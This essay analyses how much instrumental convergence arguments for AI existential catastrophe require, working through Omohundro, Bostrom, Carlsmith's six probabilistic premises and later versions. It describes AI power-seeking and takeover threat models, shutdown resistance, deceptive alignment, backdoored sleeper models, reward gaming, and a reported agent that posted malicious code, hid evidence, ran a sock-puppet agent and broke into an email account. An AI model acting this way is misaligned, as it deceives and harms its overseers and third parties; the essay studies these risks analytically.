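# How Much Instrumental Convergence the Argument for AI Catastrophe Needs

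## Instrumental convergence and arguments built from premises

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake), so agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue them. The idea comes from work on artificial intelligence in the late 2000s. It is attractive in that field because an observer could use it to predict something about how a future AI system will behave without knowing its goals.

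Many arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) depend on the forecast that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, usually stated as one premise in a list. "Tend to" could mean anything from nearly every such system trying to take over the world to a few of them sometimes holding on to more computing power than they need.

### Omohundro's chess robot

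*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) was the first well-known statement of instrumental convergence. Omohundro, a computer scientist, posted the paper in November 2007, but authors usually cite it as 2008 because it appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. This definition leaves open how hard it would be to counteract them.

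Omohundro (2009) gives his best illustration in *AGI-08 Talk*, a ten-minute talk on the paper, where he describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it will rate any action that lets somebody switch it off very low, and will act to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. It will do all this without anyone programming in malice or a fear of death. But the argument depends a good deal on the assumption that the robot does not, to begin with, care whom it hurts in getting those resources. If it also had the goal of respecting other people's property, it would still have a reason to want more computers, but it would have a reason not to steal them.

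Omohundro expects self-improvement to produce such single-minded systems. A system that can rewrite its own software has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles without ever ending up better off by their own standards. According to a standard theorem in economics, an agent without any such flaws behaves as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and chose the action with the highest expected number. If self-improvement leads to such an agent, the agent will give no weight to anything its utility function leaves out.

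### Bostrom's thesis and its two halves

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its name. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, credits Omohundro with pioneering the topic but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes serves nearly everyone's goals.

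Bostrom pairs the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A very capable system could care only about counting grains of sand. If so, we can infer little about an agent's final goals from its intelligence alone, and the instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to recover some predictive power. Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a broad range of goals and circumstances, and he infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

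That sentence combines two claims, that certain means help with most goals and that agents will in fact pursue those means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls these Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and adds a third, much stronger claim about pursuit on a catastrophic scale.

The usefulness claim could be true in a world with no agents in it at all, in the way that it is true that ladders help with reaching high shelves. The behavior claim is a forecast, and it needs more. The agent has to notice that the means would help, which Bostrom thinks becomes more likely as intelligence rises. The means has to be worth its price. And nothing else the agent cares about can weigh too heavily on the other side. Bostrom's own discussion of the subgoals is full of cases where one of these conditions fails, and he lists five subgoals:

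- Survival. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around, so it has a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Preservation of its final goals. An agent whose goals somebody has rewritten will stop working toward the old ones. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or change bodies. Still, an agent might alter its own goals to make a promise credible to others, or delete part of a goal that costs more to store than it will ever matter.
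- Better cognition. Sharper reasoning and more information make for better decisions, but they cost time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom also doubts that agents have a strong general reason to iron out every inconsistency in their beliefs, since one that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by keeping a few. Here he is noticeably more cautious than Omohundro.
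- Better technology. It turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values. Against that the agent has to set the cost of developing the technology and learning to use it.
- Resources. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and a modest goal need not put a ceiling on the appetite. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check, and check again, that it really has made 32, provided that the checking costs it nothing it cares about. But an agent with no cheap way to expand, or one whose rivals already hold everything within reach, may not find expansion worth the trouble.

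The word "power" hardly appears in either man's statement of the idea. Later authors made it central, as Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and so turned a thesis about five subgoals into a premise about seeking power. Tarsney also observes that many if not all of the usual subgoals fit under power. An agent that survives, for example, keeps at least some power to pursue its goals, which it would lose entirely if destroyed.

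Bostrom's formulation contains no quantities. "Many" agents, a "wide range" of goals and "likely" are compatible with a tendency that is nearly universal and with one that is merely common. They also leave open how far an agent would go. His closing example, a system that wants only to calculate digits of pi, shows how much an agent's behavior depends on the options available to it. The system would cooperate with people as long as cooperation promised more digits, and would turn against them once it expected to get more digits by destroying them, even though its final goal had not changed.

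### Arguments built from premises

In a premise-by-premise argument, the writer breaks the case for a conclusion into steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines the estimates. This is appealing partly because two people who disagree about the overall probability can find out which step they disagree about. The best-known example in this field is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), whose six premises lead from the feasibility of advanced AI systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070.

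Carlsmith asks the reader to judge each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The resulting number is a conditional probability. For two premises A and B the rule for combining them is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose A is "companies deploy capable AI systems with goals their designers did not intend" and B is "some of those systems take control of humanity". If someone gives A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 20% assuming A, then the probability of both is 10%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, A comes true in 500, and B comes true in 100 of those.

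The probability assigned to B has to be conditional on A. In this example B can only happen in futures where A does, so its probability across all 1,000 futures is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Multiplying that figure by the 50% probability of A would count the doubt about A twice and give 5%, half the right answer.

Longer lists work the same way, with each new factor conditional on all the earlier premises. Since no factor can exceed 100%, adding a premise either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. The product is also proportional to each factor, so evidence that halves the conditional probability of one premise without affecting the others halves the total. But the product is only the probability that all the premises are true. Carlsmith treats his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could also occur if one of his premises were false.

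### Existential catastrophe and disempowerment

The last step on such a list is usually that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The usual definition, which Carlsmith adopts from the philosopher Toby Ord, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three forms this could take: humanity could die out, civilization could collapse and never recover, or civilization could survive but remain permanently in a terrible form, with little or no value. So an outcome can count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people live through it.

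Philosophers dispute the details of how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the alternatives, including definitions based on lost expected value rather than lost potential, which Ord uses. Expected-value definitions can have odd results. Carlsmith notes that on some versions, merely learning that the universe is much smaller than people had thought could qualify as a catastrophe, because it lowers the expected value of the future.

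Disempowerment, by contrast, means in Carlsmith's sense that more or less all humans, collectively and permanently, lose power to AI systems without having chosen to. This does not require a single dominant machine. Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no one human or human institution rules the world. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position. Disempowerment also differs from takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats it as a real question what must be true for AI systems' gain in power to cause humanity's loss of it.

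Disempowerment is also not a catastrophe by definition. Ord's definition of "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans might create, so someone who expected AI systems to build a splendid future could accept that humans will lose control but deny that the loss would be catastrophic. Carlsmith thinks disempowerment would very likely be a catastrophe, but he makes this a separate premise.

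### How strong the premise is and how strong it has to be

A premise can be true in a weak form that doesn't support the conclusion. This is easy to miss, as an example with invented figures shows. In the example, companies have already deployed AI systems with unintended goals, and the premise is that "these systems will seek power". The weak reading, that some of them will at times gather more resources than their task calls for, has a 90% chance of being true. The strong reading, that some will seek enough power to disempower humanity if they succeed, has a 12% chance. The example also assumes that if any systems do seek that much power, there is a 75% chance that they succeed, and that humanity loses control in no other way.

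The risk is then 12% × 75%, or 9%. The weak reading gives the same answer if the next step is adjusted to match. Some system grabs a little extra in 90% of cases, but only a tenth of those cases end in disempowerment, and 90% × 10% is again 9%. It is a mistake to multiply the 90% from the weak reading by the 75% from the strong one. Each number looks defensible by itself, but together they give a risk of almost 68%.

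An argument with a weak premise can still succeed if its other premises are strong enough. Tarsney identifies two further premises needed to get from convergence to catastrophe: that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they release a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it, and that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity. An author with strong support for both can rely on a weaker claim about the tendency itself. The question is therefore how weak a form of instrumental convergence an argument can use, given its other premises, and still give its conclusion a substantial probability.

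There are four answers to how much instrumental convergence the argument needs. Thorstad holds that it needs a strong thesis, on which a wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Taken at face value, Carlsmith's wording seems to require only a modest tendency, since his premises say only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways and that the damage adds up. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the answer depends on how easy takeover would be, because the usefulness of power better predicts the behavior of agents that have a real chance of near-total control. Finally, the conclusion may not need any such tendency. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes a scenario, from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually hand over the economy, the state and culture to machines and lose control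 of their civilization without any AI system having to seize it.

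## Carlsmith's six premises and where power-seeking enters them

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. His argument concerns AI systems with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. For example, it could judge about as well as a person can what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

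AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. An APS system does not have to be better than people at everything, and several narrower programs working together can count as a single APS system.

The premises also use the term "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. An AI system engages in misaligned power-seeking when it tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A system is practically PS-aligned if it never does this on any input it will in fact receive.

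The probabilities below are conditional ones, and the last column multiplies them as the list goes on.

| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It is possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to build ones that would not be, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
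| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all humans. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Thorstad, who works mainly from a shorter version that Carlsmith prepared for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, calls the Timelines premise "Possibility" and the High-Impact Failures premise "Power-Seeking".

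### The reasons for the numbers

Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines is a personal forecast, and his report contains little argument for it. He drew on research by his colleagues, including a model that put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%, and on expert surveys whose results depended heavily on the wording of the question. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he considers anything under 10% strangely confident.

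Carlsmith gives Incentives 80%, mostly because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so much of what people want done, such as running a company or a series of experiments. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, companies might build APS systems because that is the cheapest way to get the work done. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialized programs do the work without adding up to an APS system. He is wary of his intuitions here, since people have often been wrong to think that a machine would need an ability that humans use for the same task.

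Carlsmith gives Disempowerment 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of everyone on Earth losing control. Disasters on that scale could also lead governments to ban products or sign treaties. But a world that has already allowed that much damage is in serious trouble. Carlsmith gives Catastrophe 95% and says he hasn't thought about it very much.

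The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six. He doesn't put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. A three-premise version of the argument in an appendix also gives about 5%. Reviewers of his report reached very different totals.

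By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a talk that March, he explained that he had become more worried, especially about the four premises from Incentives through Disempowerment. Raising each of those four probabilities by about a fifth is enough to double the total.

### The hypothesis behind the premises

Carlsmith introduces instrumental convergence outside his six premises, in his discussion of alignment, as a hypothesis about how one kind of fault in an AI system leads to another.

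The first kind of fault is misaligned behavior, which Carlsmith defines as unintended behavior that comes from problems with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock isn't misaligned, since its objective was the intended one. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a poor presentation.

Most misaligned behavior doesn't involve seeking power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system runs an electrical grid serving two towns, A and B. Because of a flaw in its objectives, the system sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could be very bad for the people of town B, but the system doesn't hack into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resist when people try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks faults like this are much less dangerous than misaligned power-seeking,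 because the power the system already has limits the harm it can do, and people can step in.

He then distinguishes two standards of safety. A fully PS-aligned system does no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. Practical PS-alignment covers only the inputs the system will actually receive. Suppose the grid system would take over a neighboring utility only if a hurricane and a cyberattack struck in the same hour. If the two never coincide, the system is practically but not fully PS-aligned.

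The hypothesis concerns APS systems that are less than fully aligned and whose misaligned behavior includes strategic planning in pursuit of a problematic objective. Carlsmith claims that "in general and by default" we should expect such a system to be less than fully PS-aligned too, because power is, almost by definition, useful for achieving objectives. An agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them, and a strategically aware planner can notice this.

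He also offers some evidence from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. The hiders got rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team got rewards for touching the blocks and ramps in that world, but both learned to control them. The hiders used blocks to wall themselves in, the seekers used a ramp to get over the wall, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did. The experimenters also weren't trying to discourage the behavior. So the result shows that agents can learn to grab resources simply because they're useful, but we can't infer much from it about systems whose developers have trained them not to.

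Carlsmith's hypothesis could be true of systems that never seek power in practice, because a single physically possible input on which a system would seek power is enough to make it less than fully PS-aligned. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much power such systems would seek. But it does make misalignment in general relevant to existential risk. If it were false, we might expect most flawed objectives to produce accidents like the one on the grid.

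### Two objections from human behavior

One objection is that humans plan and are strategically aware, yet most don't seem especially hungry for power. Carlsmith cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who offers women as an example of highly intelligent beings who did not become conquerors.

Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on their capabilities and circumstances as well as their aims. Most people are about as capable as those around them, face legal constraints, and have ethical commitments they care about for their own sake. He argues that nearly everyone wants some power when it is easy to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort is so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars.

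I expect most readers to agree about the check, but in that example the money is the person's to take, so nobody loses anything. Misaligned power-seeking is more like cashing a check made out to somebody else, which many people would refuse to do even if they were sure to get away with it. Carlsmith allows for this by counting ethical commitments among the things that hold people back. So his reply works best for AI systems that lack such commitments and have an easy way to gain power.

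The other objection is that humans seek power because evolution often favored ancestors who did, and AI systems won't share that history. Carlsmith mentions versions by Pinker and by the scientists Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. He thinks some versions miss the point, because the case for instrumental convergence isn't based on human nature. A planner with no evolutionary past could still find money and computing power useful. He adds that some ways of training AI systems resemble evolution.

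Carlsmith takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. AI developers will be trying to produce systems that don't seek power, whereas evolution had no such aim. Training an APS system to avoid misaligned power-seeking over a wide enough range of inputs might not be very hard.

### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of the systems people actually build. He imagines a more sophisticated version of the grid system, which plans strategically to send electricity only to town A but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Ordinary training might produce systems like this. Developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they can observe, which might also train systems not to consider it, even if other misaligned behavior remains.

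Carlsmith has doubts about how well this would work. The system would understand how power could help it but would have to ignore this whenever it made a plan, which he calls "a delicate dance". The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested to him a comparison with humans, who rarely consider murdering anyone, perhaps because their upbringing so firmly reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith points out that murder hardly ever serves people's aims, so they lose little by never thinking about it. He would expect people to consider it much more in a violent and lawless place, where it served their aims more often. If AI systems are similar, training against power-seeking would be least reliable when power is most useful.

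A system could also have a flawed objective that rules out power-seeking. The grid system might aim to send electricity only to town A, but rate any plan for gaining power very poorly. Carlsmith suspects that the difficulty of building such systems is closely related to the difficulty of getting objectives right in general.

Most generally, Carlsmith concedes that this step is one of his top candidates for places where the argument's abstractions might mislead. The hypothesis depends on the prediction that we should expect a system to seek power in a situation if it would be planning toward a problematic objective there, seeking power would serve that objective, and the system is in a position to recognize this. The prediction is reasonable for a system that plans roughly as a person plans a trip, but it may not be for one that plans only in some looser sense. Carlsmith warns that a writer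 can slide between a loose and a strict sense within one argument. For example, someone might argue that companies will have strong incentives to build planners, meaning any program that handles long tasks, and then predict power-seeking as if those programs met the strict definition.

We can state the hypothesis without mentioning plans or objectives. Suppose a system reliably brings about some result in many complicated situations, and we expect it to go on doing so in a new situation where gaining power would help. Then we should expect it to gain power. But as Carlsmith notes, this is less convincing if developers trained the system to bring about the result without any visible power-seeking, because then it isn't clear which part of its behavior will carry over. Restating the hypothesis this way therefore doesn't settle how far training can prevent power-seeking. Carlsmith later revised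 his own account to give more weight to how easy it would be for AI systems to take over.

### How the hypothesis supports Alignment Difficulty

Alignment Difficulty is the premise that practically PS-aligned APS systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are attractive enough for someone to deploy. It doesn't imply that most APS systems would seek power, or that nobody could build a practically PS-aligned one. The premise would be false if such systems were fairly easy to build, or if they were hard to build but misaligned systems that someone would deploy were about as hard.

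To argue that aligned systems are hard to build, Carlsmith starts with two general problems in controlling an AI system's objectives:

- Developers often train a system on a measure that only roughly tracks what they want. In one case a system learning to complete a boat race got rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks again and again.
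- Even a perfect measure only selects for systems that score well, and a system can score well for the wrong reason. If a green arrow marks the exit in every maze used for training, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

Neither example involves power. A boat going in circles is closer to the faulty grid than to a takeover. Carlsmith needs instrumental convergence here because it gives him a reason to expect that similar mistakes in a strategically aware planner would lead to power-seeking on some inputs.

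At this stage, Carlsmith claims only that less than fully aligned APS systems will have "at least some tendency" toward misaligned power-seeking. He then asks how hard it would be to prevent this in practice. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "any" in the definition of practical PS-alignment, since a single failure on an input the system actually receives violates it.

Developers could try to prevent failures without getting the objectives exactly right. They could build systems that care only about the near future, which have less to gain from power that takes a long time to acquire, or specialists that are good at biology but bad at hacking. They could also limit what a system is able to do, much as a company keeps a contractor out of its bank account. Carlsmith thinks all of these could help. But customers will want AI systems that handle long and varied tasks, and restrictions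 may stop working as systems become more capable.

Instrumental convergence could also make a misaligned system look attractive to deploy. A system with long-term objectives may be able to achieve more of them once it is in use, so it has a reason to behave well while its developers are testing it. Carlsmith doesn't rely heavily on this, because the system would have to care about what happens after the tests, have enough to gain from deployment, and avoid detection by people who will be looking for this kind of deception.

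A misaligned system could also be attractive just because it is useful. Carlsmith asks us to imagine that scientists have engineered chimpanzees that are more intelligent than humans and will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew the chimps might seize power given the chance, somebody would probably use them during a pandemic.

Carlsmith's 40% reflects the gap between full and practical PS-alignment. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult but is much less sure how difficult practical PS-alignment would be. He finds it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way". He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, and the threat of lawsuits and regulation to make companies reluctant to deploy systems they are unsure about.

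Thorstad summarizes the role of instrumental convergence a little differently. He takes the case for Alignment Difficulty to be that it's hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. That is an important part of Carlsmith's case, but a system could have goals that power would help it achieve and still be practically PS-aligned, because it is too limited or too closely watched to act on them. So someone could accept the claim Thorstad describes and still think Alignment Difficulty is false.

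Carlsmith doesn't give instrumental convergence its own probability, so we can't tell how much of his doubt about Alignment Difficulty is doubt about the hypothesis. Suppose the premise can only be true if the hypothesis is. Someone who is certain of the hypothesis and thinks there is a 40% chance that the engineering is hard enough will give the premise 40%. So will someone who gives the hypothesis 80% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineering is hard enough if the hypothesis is true. These two people disagree about instrumental convergence, but their six probabilities could be the same. The disagreement would be easier to see in a list like the one in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which includes a separate claim that some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

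### How it supports High-Impact Failures

High-Impact Failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. For comparison, Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. If companies have deployed thousands of APS systems, a small fraction of them could do this much damage even if the rest behave well.

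Thorstad says that defenders of this premise appeal to the fact that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. This is right, but an earlier premise, Alignment Difficulty, already includes much of what that fact is meant to support. The 65% assumes Alignment Difficulty, so it assumes that systems which would seek power in use are much easier to build than systems which would not, and that the power-seeking ones look attractive to deploy.

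That explains why Carlsmith's reasons are mostly about people. He expects developers to vary widely in how careful they are, and he is pessimistic about international cooperation, partly because of how countries have handled climate change. Once the less responsible developers start using risky systems, he thinks others will feel pressure to follow. But he also expects smaller incidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. He adds that the systems might be too limited to do this much damage, and that companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

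Alignment Difficulty doesn't establish how much power the systems would seek. Carlsmith says that not all misaligned power-seeking is particularly harmful, but he chooses not to narrow the definition. He mentions Garfinkel's example of a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as people tell it. A world full of such robots could make Alignment Difficulty true without causing anywhere near $1 trillion of damage. Training might also remove the worst behavior, such as directly harming people, but leave milder power-seeking.

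So High-Impact Failures requires a stronger, or at least more damaging, tendency to seek power than Alignment Difficulty does, and Disempowerment requires more still. For both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, though, the combined effect of many systems counts.

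## How other versions of the argument state the power-seeking premise

One of Carlsmith's premises predicts that some deployed AI systems will seek power in harmful ways. Other writers state this step differently. Some say only that power would be useful to AI systems, while others predict that AI systems will seek it. Some derive power-seeking from the way developers train these systems. A few give arguments in which no premise mentions power.

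We can test how much each argument depends on its claim about power by removing that claim, or interpreting it to mean only that power is useful, and checking what still follows.

### Power as something useful

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini state the premise most mildly in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They define instrumental convergence as the claim that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. They write that this thesis "seems to suggest" that many AI systems will develop these subgoals, and they advise readers to treat the whole argument as an attempt to show that its conclusion is plausible, not to prove it.

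Most of their argument depends on that cautious step. They go on to explain how AI systems that seek power might get it, and why this could lead to conflict with people over resources. If the systems don't seek power, these explanations mostly don't apply. But people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, in which case, as Bales and colleagues point out, the problem doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. People might also hand over power because it is convenient, as when a military lets AI systems control its drones.

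The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is credited with the point that safety depends on whether power would serve the goals that future AI systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. Power could be useful for nearly every conceivable goal but not for the ones developers end up creating, or it could be useful for only a few goals that include those. An argument could therefore do without the claim about a "wide variety" of goals if it had good evidence about the goals AI systems will have.

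As Thorstad notes, many later writers define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals are useful, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue them. Some of these writers say the subgoals help with "almost any" final goal rather than with a wide range of them. This covers more goals, but it still isn't a claim about what any agent will do.

### Power as something AI systems will pursue

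Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restates the thesis from his 2012 paper, including the inference that many agents will probably pursue what is useful to them. The thesis is the last of three steps in his argument that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. First, the earliest superintelligent system might get so far ahead of everyone else that it could shape the future as it liked. Second, we can't assume that it would share human values. Third, even the pi-calculating system from his earlier paper would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats. People could be a threat, and their bodies and surroundings are made of matter the system could use.

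Without the last step, Bostrom's argument leaves us with an extremely powerful system that doesn't care about people, but might just calculate pi and leave everyone alone. Adding only the claim that resources would be useful to the system makes the danger greater, because a system with such a large lead could take them easily.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose argument Thorstad compares to Carlsmith's, also defines instrumental convergence in terms of usefulness. But he wants to show that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, so he needs to predict what AI systems will do. His first three premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that they will build it, and that some of it will be misaligned. The fourth is that some of these capable, misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity. The fifth is that they will then succeed, which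 is almost true by definition because Dung calls a system capable only when it would succeed if it tried.

To support the fourth premise, Dung argues that an AI system that optimizes for a goal will pursue anything that helps achieve it, provided the system believes it can succeed and expects the pursuit to help the goal more than hinder it. He expects that, for a system able to disempower humanity, doing so would help its goal a lot and hinder it little.

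Dung considers the objection that an AI system might have a messy mixture of motives, as people do, and that some of these might restrain it. He replies in part that in standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal. This fits awkwardly with his defense of his third premise, which relies on cases where a trained system ended up with a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. If training can fail to instill the intended goal, it might also fail to produce a system that optimizes for any single goal.

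Without Dung's fourth premise, we are left with AI systems that could take over but may never try. He notes that somebody might still, out of malice or recklessness, build one that tries. Only one system has to try for the premise to be true. If many companies and governments build capable, misaligned systems, Dung's conclusion would therefore still follow even if nearly all of those systems behaved well.

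Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares need a much more reliable tendency to seek power in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as though it wants things, and that developers using current methods can't choose what it ends up wanting. They predict that a superintelligent system would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends, leaving people with nothing to live on. Their conclusion covers any superintelligence built with methods like today's, so it isn't enough for one system in a thousand to behave this way. Without the prediction about resources, the system would still have strange wants, but it might be able to satisfy them without killing anyone.

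### Power-seeking as a product of training

Training might explain why a particular AI system would pursue power, which the usefulness of power doesn't explain by itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, since updated with newer experiments) takes this approach. It assumes that developers first train a system on large amounts of data and then adjust it using people's ratings of its behavior. Such ratings reward whatever looks good to the raters. In one experiment, researchers used such ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

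Ngo and colleagues claim that many goals give a system a reason to seek power, and that training would reinforce such goals. They support the second claim mainly by appealing to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system will behave well before deployment because this serves some other goal. Carlsmith also raises this possibility.

Suppose a system has picked up a goal its developers didn't intend. If the system cares only about immediate results, it will act on that goal during training and receive low rewards, and training will change the goal. But if the system cares about the distant future and knows that it is in training, it can work out that bad behavior would get its goal changed or make people less willing to use it. So it behaves well and receives high rewards. Training then reinforces the unintended goal, because that goal led to the good behavior. Once the system is in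 use and no longer gains anything by behaving well, it may start to seek power openly.

Ngo and colleagues also describe a more direct way that training could produce power-seeking. Many real tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reward a system for acquiring them until it values resources for their own sake. They compare this to the way humans evolved to want social approval, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

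If we delete instrumental convergence, the deceptive alignment route fails, because pretending to be aligned is itself an attempt to preserve a goal and gain influence. The direct route still works, since a system that values resources for their own sake doesn't need them to be useful for anything else. If we keep convergence but read it as a claim about what is useful, both routes work. The account of training then explains how AI systems end up pursuing what is useful, provided that they come to plan toward long-term goals of their own.

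The evidence for the whole chain is incomplete. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well in training but badly once the date indicated that they were in use. In the largest models, this behavior often persisted through later safety training. This is evidence that deceptive behavior can survive training, but not of how often training would create it, since the researchers put it there deliberately.

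Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human ratings, gave a warning based on similar reasoning. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly 50% if development continued as fast as possible. For the next year alone, he put it at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

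According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the concern is that this kind of training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When it encountered a maintainer of the code, it hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and defended the change. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

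This reasoning requires only that power help with whatever goals training for high scores produces, not with a wide range of goals. For instance, a system that wants high scores would have a reason to stop people from lowering them. Without even that claim, it follows that AI systems will cheat, perhaps causing great harm, but not that they will take over. The Claude example is good evidence that an agent will deceive people and break into accounts to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that an agent would try to take control of everything, which is a far larger step and wasn't needed for this task.

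### Arguments with no premise about power

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument with only two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. On their reading, the intended conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

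As stated, the second premise is only about what is possible. A superintelligent system could have a disastrous goal or a harmless one, and the premise gives no reason to expect either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than it should.

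Instrumental convergence is the usual way to fill the gap. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about the paper, one of its two authors restates the argument by saying that a superintelligent system might have a goal, "instrumental or final", that is at odds with human existence. The word "instrumental" matters because a system with a final goal compatible with human existence, such as counting grains of sand, might adopt an instrumental goal that isn't, such as taking everyone's land and electricity to count faster.

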